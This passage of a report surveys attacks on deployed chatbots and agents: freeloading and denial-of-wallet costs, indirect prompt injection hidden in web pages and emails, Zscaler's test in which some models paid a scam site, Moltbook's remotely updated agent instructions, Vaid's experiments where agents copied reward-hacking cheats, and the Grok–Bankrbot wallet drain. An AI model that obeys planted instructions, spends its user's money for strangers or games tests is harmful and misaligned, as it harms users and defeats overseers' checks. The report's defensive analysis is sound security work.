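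Paying a specialist to run the chatbot does not remove the problem. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra, a start-up that builds chatbots for other companies, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. According to eMarketer, Sierra said its abuse detection had caught all the other attempts and missed this one because of a mistake in the settings for Gap's chatbot. If so, the filter itself worked but someone had set it up wrongly, and Gap may have had little chance of noticing the mistake from outside.

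### What the extra questions cost

A deployer usually pays for the tokens that its visitors use. Kale estimates that an ordinary question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a program more than 2,000. Suppose 95 of 100 sessions are ordinary and use 250 tokens each, while the other 5 are requests for programs and use 2,000 each. The ordinary sessions use 23,750 tokens and the other five use 10,000, so 5% of the sessions account for about 30% of the tokens. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly estimates that 5 to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending.

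Both estimates are illustrations, because neither Kale nor Gogia gives measurements from a real chatbot. The 30% also depends on assuming that an ordinary session uses very few tokens. The model processes the system prompt and any retrieved passages as well as the question and the answer. If the prompt and passages add 3,000 tokens to every session, the five freeloaders use 25,000 tokens out of 333,750, or about 7.5%. Providers usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, so the freeloaders' share of the bill would fall between 7.5% and 30%.

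Off-task use can account for a large share of a shop's chatbot bill and still cost little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and without the extra 3,000, a shop with 10,000 sessions a month would pay about $34, including $10 for off-task use. Most shops would spend more than that on staff time investigating it.

Several analysts doubt that the cost matters much. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would struggle with a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale answers that free chatbots soon cut off heavy users, while a customer service chatbot often has no limit and may run a more capable model. The interest in Dezendorf's project gives Kale some support, since Dezendorf says it appealed to programmers who were tired of paying for AI tools. But Chipotle ended the arrangement quickly, and although several hundred people marked the project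 as a favourite, that does not show how many used it.

Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, points out that most large organisations either pay a flat fee or run their own models, so extra questions may not add to the bill. That argument works for a company of Amazon's size, but it is weaker for small websites like those in the plugin study, whose owners often pay the provider directly for each request or buy a plan with a fixed allowance. The opinion piece *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers well.

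Deliberate overuse is a more serious possibility. In a "denial of wallet" attack, someone floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up its owner's bill. A spending cap limits the bill, but the chatbot stops working for everyone once the cap is reached. Kaya and colleagues found 13 chatbots that had stopped working because they had used up their OpenAI quota. There is no sign that attackers caused this, and the owners may have forgotten to top up their accounts, but an attacker could produce the same result.

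St-Maurice thinks few people will bother to use a shop's chatbot for their own tasks, but he calls the practice "only the tip of the iceberg" because a chatbot that writes code for strangers may do other things for them too. The plugin tests suggest he is partly right. They show that a strict prompt can stop the chatbot from writing code and still leave a tool exposed. A shop that fixes the visible problem may therefore learn little about the exposed tool, which is more dangerous.

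### Limits a deployer can set

The cheapest remedy is a stricter system prompt, preferably one that names the tasks people are likely to try. It adds a few tokens to each session and worked well in the simulated shop when the plugin kept the roles separate. However, it will sometimes make the chatbot refuse real customers. A ban on programming would cause problems for a shop that sells programmable thermostats, and a ban on anything unrelated to boots might stop the chatbot from helping a customer with blisters.

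Another option is a small language model built for one subject, such as the ingredients in a company's food products. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester recommends these models, which a company can host and lock down itself. A model that never learned to program well is of little use to someone who wants free code. Leggett calls this the most expensive approach, and a small model may also handle unusual questions badly, though handling them is part of the reason to use generative AI.

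Some companies narrow the material their chatbot draws on. CX Foundation describes a bank whose help library had grown to 15,000 articles. The bank took 50 of its best service staff off their normal work for three months to review and rewrite the answers. This should make the chatbot's answers more reliable, but a general model can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a program.

A second model can screen requests before the main model answers them. Gary Longsine, chief executive of Intrinsic Security, expects this to be reasonably effective but to use extra tokens and perhaps add a delay. In the example above, a screening model that read all the ordinary sessions and the opening requests of the other five would process about 24,000 tokens to save 10,000. It would pay for itself only if its tokens cost less than about 40% as much as the main model's, which could be achieved with a small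 model. Longsine suggests running it in parallel with the main model to reduce the delay, though the shop would then pay for part of any answer it throws away.

Companies can screen a chatbot's replies as well as the requests it receives, but Alonso complains that they watch the requests and neglect the replies. Off-topic tasks are often easier to detect in the reply, because a visitor can disguise a request for a program as a question about comics, but the reply will still contain recognizable code. A shop that sells boots could block any reply containing computer code and would rarely inconvenience a customer. Essays and recipes are harder to catch this way.

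Session limits reduce the damage without requiring anyone to judge what a question is about. With a cap of 1,000 tokens per session, the five freeloaders in the example could use at most 5,000 tokens, or about 17% of the new total. But they could get back to 10,000 by splitting the work over two sessions each, and a customer with a complicated warranty claim might hit the cap halfway through. Kale prefers to combine limits with monitoring that flags sessions unlike normal support conversations. He says most companies have done none of this because they never thought their chatbot was worth stealing from.

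The tools a chatbot uses need their own protection. Kaya and colleagues had a language model add explicit warnings against misuse to the tools' instructions, and attacks then succeeded 40 to 75% less often. The change took little effort, but the warnings were still only instructions to the model, and some attacks still worked. Ordinary code can set a firmer limit, as in the refund program that rejects old orders. Similarly, a notice tool that accepted only one staff channel and a fixed list of topics could not be used to send everyone a link.

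Checks on a chatbot's tools also have to establish who is making a request. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned more than $50,000 for reporting flaws in customer service chatbots. Some of these chatbots could email a customer a copy of the conversation. De Ceukelaire posed as a genuine customer and used this feature to send other people deceptive messages from the company's real address. Heaton notes that even a chatbot with no prompt injection problem could be misused this way if its tools did not verify the sender.

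Heaton advises businesses to list every action their chatbot can take and to require a second check, ideally by a person, for any that move money or data. Removing a tool is simpler and safer, but deployers have been adding them. The most popular plugin in the study added support for tools in February 2025, and by April, 144 of its chatbots had them switched on, including 42 with tools that the website's owner had built for jobs such as tracking orders. A shop can give up emailed transcripts with little inconvenience, but if it removes order tracking, the customers who used it will have to phone instead.

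## Instructions hidden in material that chatbots read

A chatbot with tools can act on instructions hidden in the web pages, emails and files it reads. Anyone who writes such material can attempt this attack, called indirect prompt injection, and the deployer and user may never see the instructions.

### From a web page to an action

In a small test described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections containing six notes to AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. He then asked his own AI system about the bins, as a resident might.

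To answer, an agent fetches the page and software extracts its text. The page's styling can make a passage tiny or white on white in a browser, but the extractor discards the styling and keeps the words. Two of Saxton's notes were in parts of the page that extractors ignore. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, "no different from the collection days". A resident would have read that the service cost £52 a year, while the model received both that price and, a little further down, a request to say that the service was free.

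Whether a chatbot obeys a hidden instruction depends partly on its training, which should teach it to treat a web page as information rather than as instructions. It also seems to depend on how well the instruction fits the task. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth visible only to software, and asked for complete answer sheets. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem. An extra algebra problem is harder to recognize as an attack than an instruction to email someone's passwords, because it resembles the rest of the quiz.

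The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on which tools the model has. Five of Saxton's six notes contained instructions that required tools, such as running a command or emailing his configuration files to a stranger. A model without tools could have followed only the sixth, by giving him the wrong price. A browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, as Anthropic points out, and an attacker who influences the model may be able to use all of these abilities. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, describes a browser assistant that can only summarise as "low-risk" and one that can send emails or make payments as a "high-impact target".

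The person who plants hidden instructions often owns the page, but job applicants, marketplace sellers and email senders also write material that other people's agents read, and agents now post some of this material themselves. The methods of hiding text are old. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white-on-white text, once used to fool search engines, has turned up in a US court filing.

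### How much of it is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups, and kept those that served as instructions to a machine. The researchers also added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. In total, they confirmed 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages.

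About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as the headers, which are short technical lines that a server sends before the page. The share that people could not see rises to about 87% if text hidden by its colour, size or position is included. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances. Among the Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

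The total is a minimum because the search could miss instructions in unusual wording or other languages, and it could not find instructions inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media. A website can send hidden instructions only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, in which case the archive's crawler would never receive them.

The total is hard to turn into a rate. The researchers found 2,046 of the pages by searching Censys and Shodan for the telltale phrases, so those pages cannot be used to estimate how common such pages are. Common Crawl supplied 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 in every 100,000, from only 285 hosts. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular websites and rose sharply among those ranked below 100,000. An agent that mainly reads large news sites would therefore meet fewer of these pages than the average suggests, and one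 that searches small job boards would probably meet more.

### Why websites address machines

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instances by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the counts add up to more than the number of instances.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless output |
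| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not copy this page or train on it |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give a good review or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or the system prompt |

Many website owners have good reasons to write instructions for AI. Some want to keep personal information or copyrighted work out of training data. An employer who receives hundreds of automated job applications can ask any AI reading the advert to include a particular phrase that human applicants will leave out. *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a report by Google, describes owners who ask AIs to include certain context when summarising their page, so that readers are better informed. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research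 team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the malicious examples it quotes.

A website can also help language models without giving them instructions. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation site offers a plain-text version of every page, which language models can use easily.

The established way to give bots instructions is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a website they may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company's training crawler follows the file, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not follow it consistently. The researchers call for a standard that would let website owners state their preferences to machines without trying to trick them.

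Defence is often hard to separate from attack. Khodayari and colleagues class requests for random output as offensive, but these requests mainly target bots that copy websites, and a site owner might add one in self-defence. Over 78% of all the instances were in the website's own content rather than in anything its users had posted. Yet the same request could spoil the answer for someone who only wants an assistant to summarise the page. A model therefore cannot obey every instruction that has an innocent motive, but if it ignores everything addressed to machines, it will also miss Unit 42's warning.

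### From pranks to payment scams

Google searched Common Crawl too, mainly to find out what real attackers were trying to do. Software first picked out pages with known injection phrases, but most of these were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged with the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

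Many of the real cases were pranks, such as a hidden request for the assistant to change its tone. Other instructions were meant to promote a business or keep agents away, and one page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google found little sophistication in these cases. Most seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

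Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also a short time to establish a trend.

Other reports show more clearly that criminals are interested. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, though it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real review system. *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Forcepoint found ten more injections, whose aims included fraud and the theft of access keys. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August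 that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. By October, attackers were also using the technique in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

The most detailed case is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler. A fraudulent website posed as software documentation, and its owner had filled it with keywords to rank high in search results. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the routine fix for an error message. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, then tested it on the site with 26 models and no real money. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family.

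A second website imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and used hidden text to present itself as the official site. One model accepted it when Zscaler supplied other sources but not the real address, and another did when given only the fake page. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. That suggests an agent that checks several sources is safer than one that relies on the first page it opens, at least when one of those sources is genuine.

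Zscaler did not establish that anyone's agent had paid for the licence. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the payments were larger than the price on the website, so they may have come from earlier frauds.

### How often models obey

To measure the risk from text already on the web, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, from plain text to the server's full response, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

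The highest compliance rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Across all the models, plain text led to compliance in 3.9% of trials, the page's code in 1.1% and the full response in 0.2%. Code and full responses contain clues that a passage is hidden, which plain text lacks. But part of the difference arose because full responses were often too long for the models to process, and about a quarter of the full-response trials ended in an error. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

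The plain-text figures may also be too low. If the extractor dropped headers and comments, as Saxton's did, the instruction never reached the model in some of the plain-text trials. The small models would then have followed more than 8% of the instructions that did reach them.

Even low rates can add up. The study's 11,722 such pages in 1.2 billion are slightly fewer than one in 100,000. At roughly that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would meet one on about 1% of days. A million of these agents would read a billion pages a day and meet about 9,800 such pages. If they complied 8% of the time, they would follow the hidden instructions about 780 times a day.

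This is an illustration and not an estimate, because almost every number in it could be badly wrong:

- Without the pages from Censys and Shodan, which do not belong in a rate, the result falls to about 645.
- The 8% applies to small models summarising plain text. The two models in the study whose weights are not public complied in about 0.6% of trials, which would give about 50 cases a day.
- Agents do not choose pages at random. They may stay on popular websites, where injections are rarer, or a scammer may draw them to a particular page through search results.
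- Nobody knows how many agents there are or how much they read.

Most of those 780 cases would also do little damage. At most 170 of the 15,387 instances were attempts to obtain secrets or make an agent run a harmful command. An agent that returns random numbers is a nuisance, but its user can see that something has gone wrong.

### Training against hidden instructions

Developers' own tests suggest that training has greatly improved models' resistance to hidden instructions in 2026. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections that work, and trains its models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol in August,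 so successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18 between the two models. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

Anthropic's results differ widely across several settings. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February system card, and a later VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

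| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with extra safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% of single attempts, 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | About 31% before extra safeguards |
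| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% on average |

The rows are not directly comparable because the companies use different attackers and tasks, and some rates count single attempts while others allow many. For example, Opus 4.8 may have a worse coding result than Opus 4.6 because it faced a stronger attacker. None of the figures measures the chance that a real product will be hijacked.

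Opus 5's score in the browser is impressive, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attacks could have a true success rate of up to about 2.3% and still have failed in all of them. The Decoder describes the result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so it may include protections that another company using the same model would have to build for itself. OpenAI tested its model with GPT-Red, which had also helped to train it, so people who attack in other ways might succeed more often than OpenAI's figure suggests. Outside tests are therefore more convincing, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark.

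Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is almost worthless in security, because attackers keep looking for the remaining 1%. How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether a failed attempt makes later ones less likely to work. If each attempt on GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent. If they were, 30 attempts on Opus 4.6 at 17.8% each would almost certainly have produced a success, but the rate was only 78.6% even after 200. Repeated attempts seem to succeed eventually in some situations and never in others.

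OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google takes a similar view of its office software. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The newest models can probably resist nearly all of the crude injections that researchers have found on the web so far. But many products run older or smaller models, and their users don't benefit until the deployer switches models.

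### Keeping data apart from instructions

Deployers can also change what the model receives. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a filter called Prompt Shields and a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can distinguish it from its instructions. Spotlighting helps only to the extent that the model uses the marks, so it makes training more effective but does not replace it.

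The trials by Khodayari and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, in which an agent either keeps the page's structure when it passes text to the model or drops everything a person would not see. Dropping hidden text would have removed about 87% of the instances they found. It would also remove some useful text, such as menus that open when clicked, and attackers could respond by putting their instructions in visible text. A filter for the 54 common templates would work well until people changed the wording.

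A firmer separation uses two models. The first reads the page, has no tools, and can pass on only a particular kind of answer. The second uses the tools without seeing the page. In Saxton's example, ordinary software could require the first model to return only a price in pounds. The notes about running commands and sending emails would then not reach the second model. The note about the free subscription could still work, because zero is a valid price. This design suits narrow tasks but is awkward for an agent that has to read a long page and decide what to do next.

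### Limiting permissions and asking the user

An assistant that answers questions about bins doesn't need to send email or run commands. When an assistant does need a tool, the limit on that tool has to match the likely attack. Zscaler gave its test agent no spending limit, but a $50 cap would not have prevented a $3 payment. A list of approved sellers would have prevented it, but someone would have to keep the list up to date, and the agent could no longer buy from new sellers.

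Many purchases and messages vary too much for fixed rules to cover, so an agent can ask its user for approval before it acts. Ordinary software should generate the request and show the actual recipient and amount, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description. Requests should also be rare, because someone who has to approve forty harmless steps in an afternoon will probably approve the next one without reading it.

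Asking the user works best when the user has information that the model lacks, such as whether a friend really sent an email. It is less useful when the user can only check the same page. The fraudulent software site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so a developer whose agent asked for permission to spend $3 on a licence might well have agreed.

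## Bots that instruct other bots

Agents also take instructions from one another and from websites built for them. The best-documented example is Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. People can read it, but its rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote.

### One instruction file for every agent

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to its owner's files, messaging apps and online accounts. OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer. It can load "skills" (text files that explain how to do something) and has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist.

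*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook instructs agents. An owner installs the Moltbook skill, which tells the agent to add a step to its checklist. The agent then regularly downloads a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows its instructions to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. Because the agent fetches a fresh copy each time, whoever controls the server can give new instructions to every connected agent without asking the owners.

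An agent obeys the instructions in Moltbook's file because its owner has set it up to do so, whereas an instruction hidden in a product review works only if a model mistakes it for a command. The security company Snyk (2026) audited the skill and flagged the file as a remote address that controls the agent.

Accounts differ on how often agents fetched it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies and found that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Schlicht had already said in January that agents checked in about every 30 minutes. Both could be right, because OpenClaw's timer goes off every 30 minutes by default, whether or not the Moltbook step is due.

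To find out how closely agents followed the files, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to them and compared activity on the site before and after each one. The four clearest shifts were these:

| Date in 2026 | Change to the files | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | A new agent's first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 on average |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
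| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | A shorter checklist, with a rule against posting just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

These figures don't all measure obedience. Moltbook's server also enforced limits on posting, so the drop on 8 February may only mean that the server turned new agents away. After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, the share of such posts in the main forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts declined too. The change in March is better evidence, since a server cannot easily enforce a request to post only with good reason. But Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after it, and agents were leaving the site anyway. Of those that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had become inactive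 by the end of the 40-day study.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carried out numbered steps and ignored general encouragement. The files had long recommended upvoting good posts, for example, but agents rarely did so. When upvoting became an explicit step, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, which is weak support for that conclusion.

### Who was behind 1.5 million agents

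Within days of its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found a way into the site's database and counted about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that nothing limited registrations, so one person could create a huge number of agents with a short program. People could also pose as agents and post directly.

Later counts are hard to reconcile with this. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

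Part of the difference comes from what they counted. Wiz looked at the database three days after the launch and divided all registrations by all owners, although most of those agents may never have posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected profiles until 9 March, by which time more people had joined. Their conclusion about bot farms goes too far, because one person can open many accounts on X. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture, and the typical one had no followers. The number of people behind those profiles could be close to 107,000 or far lower.

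Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* praised the site's way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". Moltbook is still running. Digital Today reported that a few days after the sale, Moltbook revised its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Owners are therefore responsible for their agents' actions even though Meta can rewrite the checklist those agents follow.

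### Instructions in the posts

The file also told agents to read each other's posts, which were another source of instructions. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that prompts action in 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%). Agents were more likely to reply with a warning to these posts than to others. Among all the replies Manik and Wang could classify, though, agreement was more common than warnings.

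The 18.4% figure comes from matching posts against a word list that includes "do", "use", "should" and "how to". A post needed only one match, so "how do I know that I exist?" would count, while a politely worded request for a password might not. Another word list picked out the warnings. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, so their figures describe only how agents wrote to each other.

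A narrower search produced a much smaller number. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found 506 prompt injections among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first days, or about 2% of the total. Some tried to make other agents upvote posts or follow accounts. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative agents behaved this way because their owners had told them to. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), the most effective attacks on Moltbook were philosophical appeals about the "liberation" of AI, which a search for commands would probably miss.

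For a short time, until Moltbook fixed its database on 1 February, anyone who found a flaw in it could, without an account, edit any post and plant instructions there. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agents reading those posts often had access to their owners' files and passwords.

There is some direct evidence that agents acted on posts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that researchers posted links to a harmless web page, which received requests from more than 1,000 internet addresses in less than a week. One address is not always one agent, and opening a link is a much smaller step than sending a stranger money. The requests are still stronger evidence than any count of words, because the agents did something outside Moltbook that a stranger had suggested.

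The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through a whole network, since "one bot's output becomes another bot's input". Agents on Moltbook may have paid too little attention to each other for that to happen. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 64.6% of comments had no logical connection to what they were answering. Agents that work together on a task have to read each other's output much more closely.

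### Cheating that spreads without an instruction

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents that give them no instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

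In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. In others, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to stay honest, and left the rest free to do either.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
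|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network, none of them cheating | 2% |
| Six neighbours in a network, at least one of them cheating | 44% |

The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater, but an agent that cheated early could then lead its neighbour to cheat, and would itself be counted as having a cheating neighbour. Other experiments avoid this problem because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what was recorded about it. In one, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

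Agents seem to have treated the acceptance of earlier cheats as permission. One sentence in the instructions had a similar effect. Of 68 agents working alone that read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. A deployer could easily write that sentence without meaning to allow cheating. But permission can't be the whole explanation, since many agents also copied rejected cheats. The record also showed them code that passed a test they could not pass honestly.

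Warnings reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated once a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, a warning still helped, but 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label. These results make the cautionary replies on Moltbook more important in practice than Manik and Wang could establish, though a programming team is very different from a forum.

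Behavior varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The networks ran only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a network of Claude agents might have had no outbreak. The ranking of companies is less certain. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

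Vaid's results may not apply to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The cheating also did not always last, since none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

### A public reply that moved money

On 4 May 2026, an agent called Bankrbot treated a reply by Grok, the chatbot on X, as a payment order, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Bankrbot sends cryptocurrency when users ask it to in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and Grok's account had one.

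Someone posted a coded payment request, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the stranger 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the money had come back.

The outcome is well established, because the transfer is on a public blockchain and the developer confirmed that Grok's reply triggered it. The exact wording of the original post is less certain, because it has been deleted and CryptoSlate could not read it. Two public lists of AI incidents include the case but add little, since the OECD's entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), is AI-generated and the AI Incident Database collects press reports.

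Both chatbots worked roughly as intended. Decoding a puzzle is a normal request to Grok, and Bankrbot was designed to turn posts into payments. The developer said an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this, but the block was missing after a rewrite. A developer who tested either chatbot alone might have found nothing wrong.

### How authority gets lost along a chain

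When one agent passes a message to another, the message usually arrives without a record of who first asked for it. Suppose the boot shop splits its chatbot's work between one agent that summarises customers' emails and another that pays refunds. A customer writes in, falsely claiming that a manager has promised a full refund. The first agent summarises this as "full refund promised, please pay" and sends the summary to the second.

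The first agent got the claim from a customer, whose word cannot override the shop's rules, but the second got it from the first agent, whose messages the shop has told it to act on. Training a model to rank its sources doesn't help here, because the message is correctly labeled as coming from the first agent. Security engineers call a program in the second agent's position a "confused deputy", meaning one that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

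Restrictions can disappear in the same way. A customer might ask a shopping assistant to find boots in size 43 but to check with her before buying. If the assistant writes "order size 43" to the shop's agent, the instruction omits her condition. Such losses are more likely in longer chains of bots. If each handover preserved the source and the conditions 95% of the time, five handovers would preserve them about 77% of the time.

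A firmer method is to send permissions separately from the text. Suppose P₀ is the set of actions the original requester has the right to order, and Dᵢ is the set the i-th agent chooses to pass on. The permissions after that agent are Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ ∩ Dᵢ, so they can shrink along the chain but never grow. Ordinary software would pass this record between agents, and the program that pays refunds would check it before paying. The stranger on X had no right to spend from Grok's wallet, so P₀ contained no such payment, and nothing Grok wrote could have added one.

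The original requester is hard to identify. An agent often works from several sources at once, such as the shop's policy, a customer's email and a supplier's web page, and nobody can reliably tell which of them led the model to act. The safest rule would allow only actions that every source has the right to order. Under that rule, an agent that had read one stranger's review could no longer pay anyone. A looser rule would keep the agent useful but bring back some of the risk.

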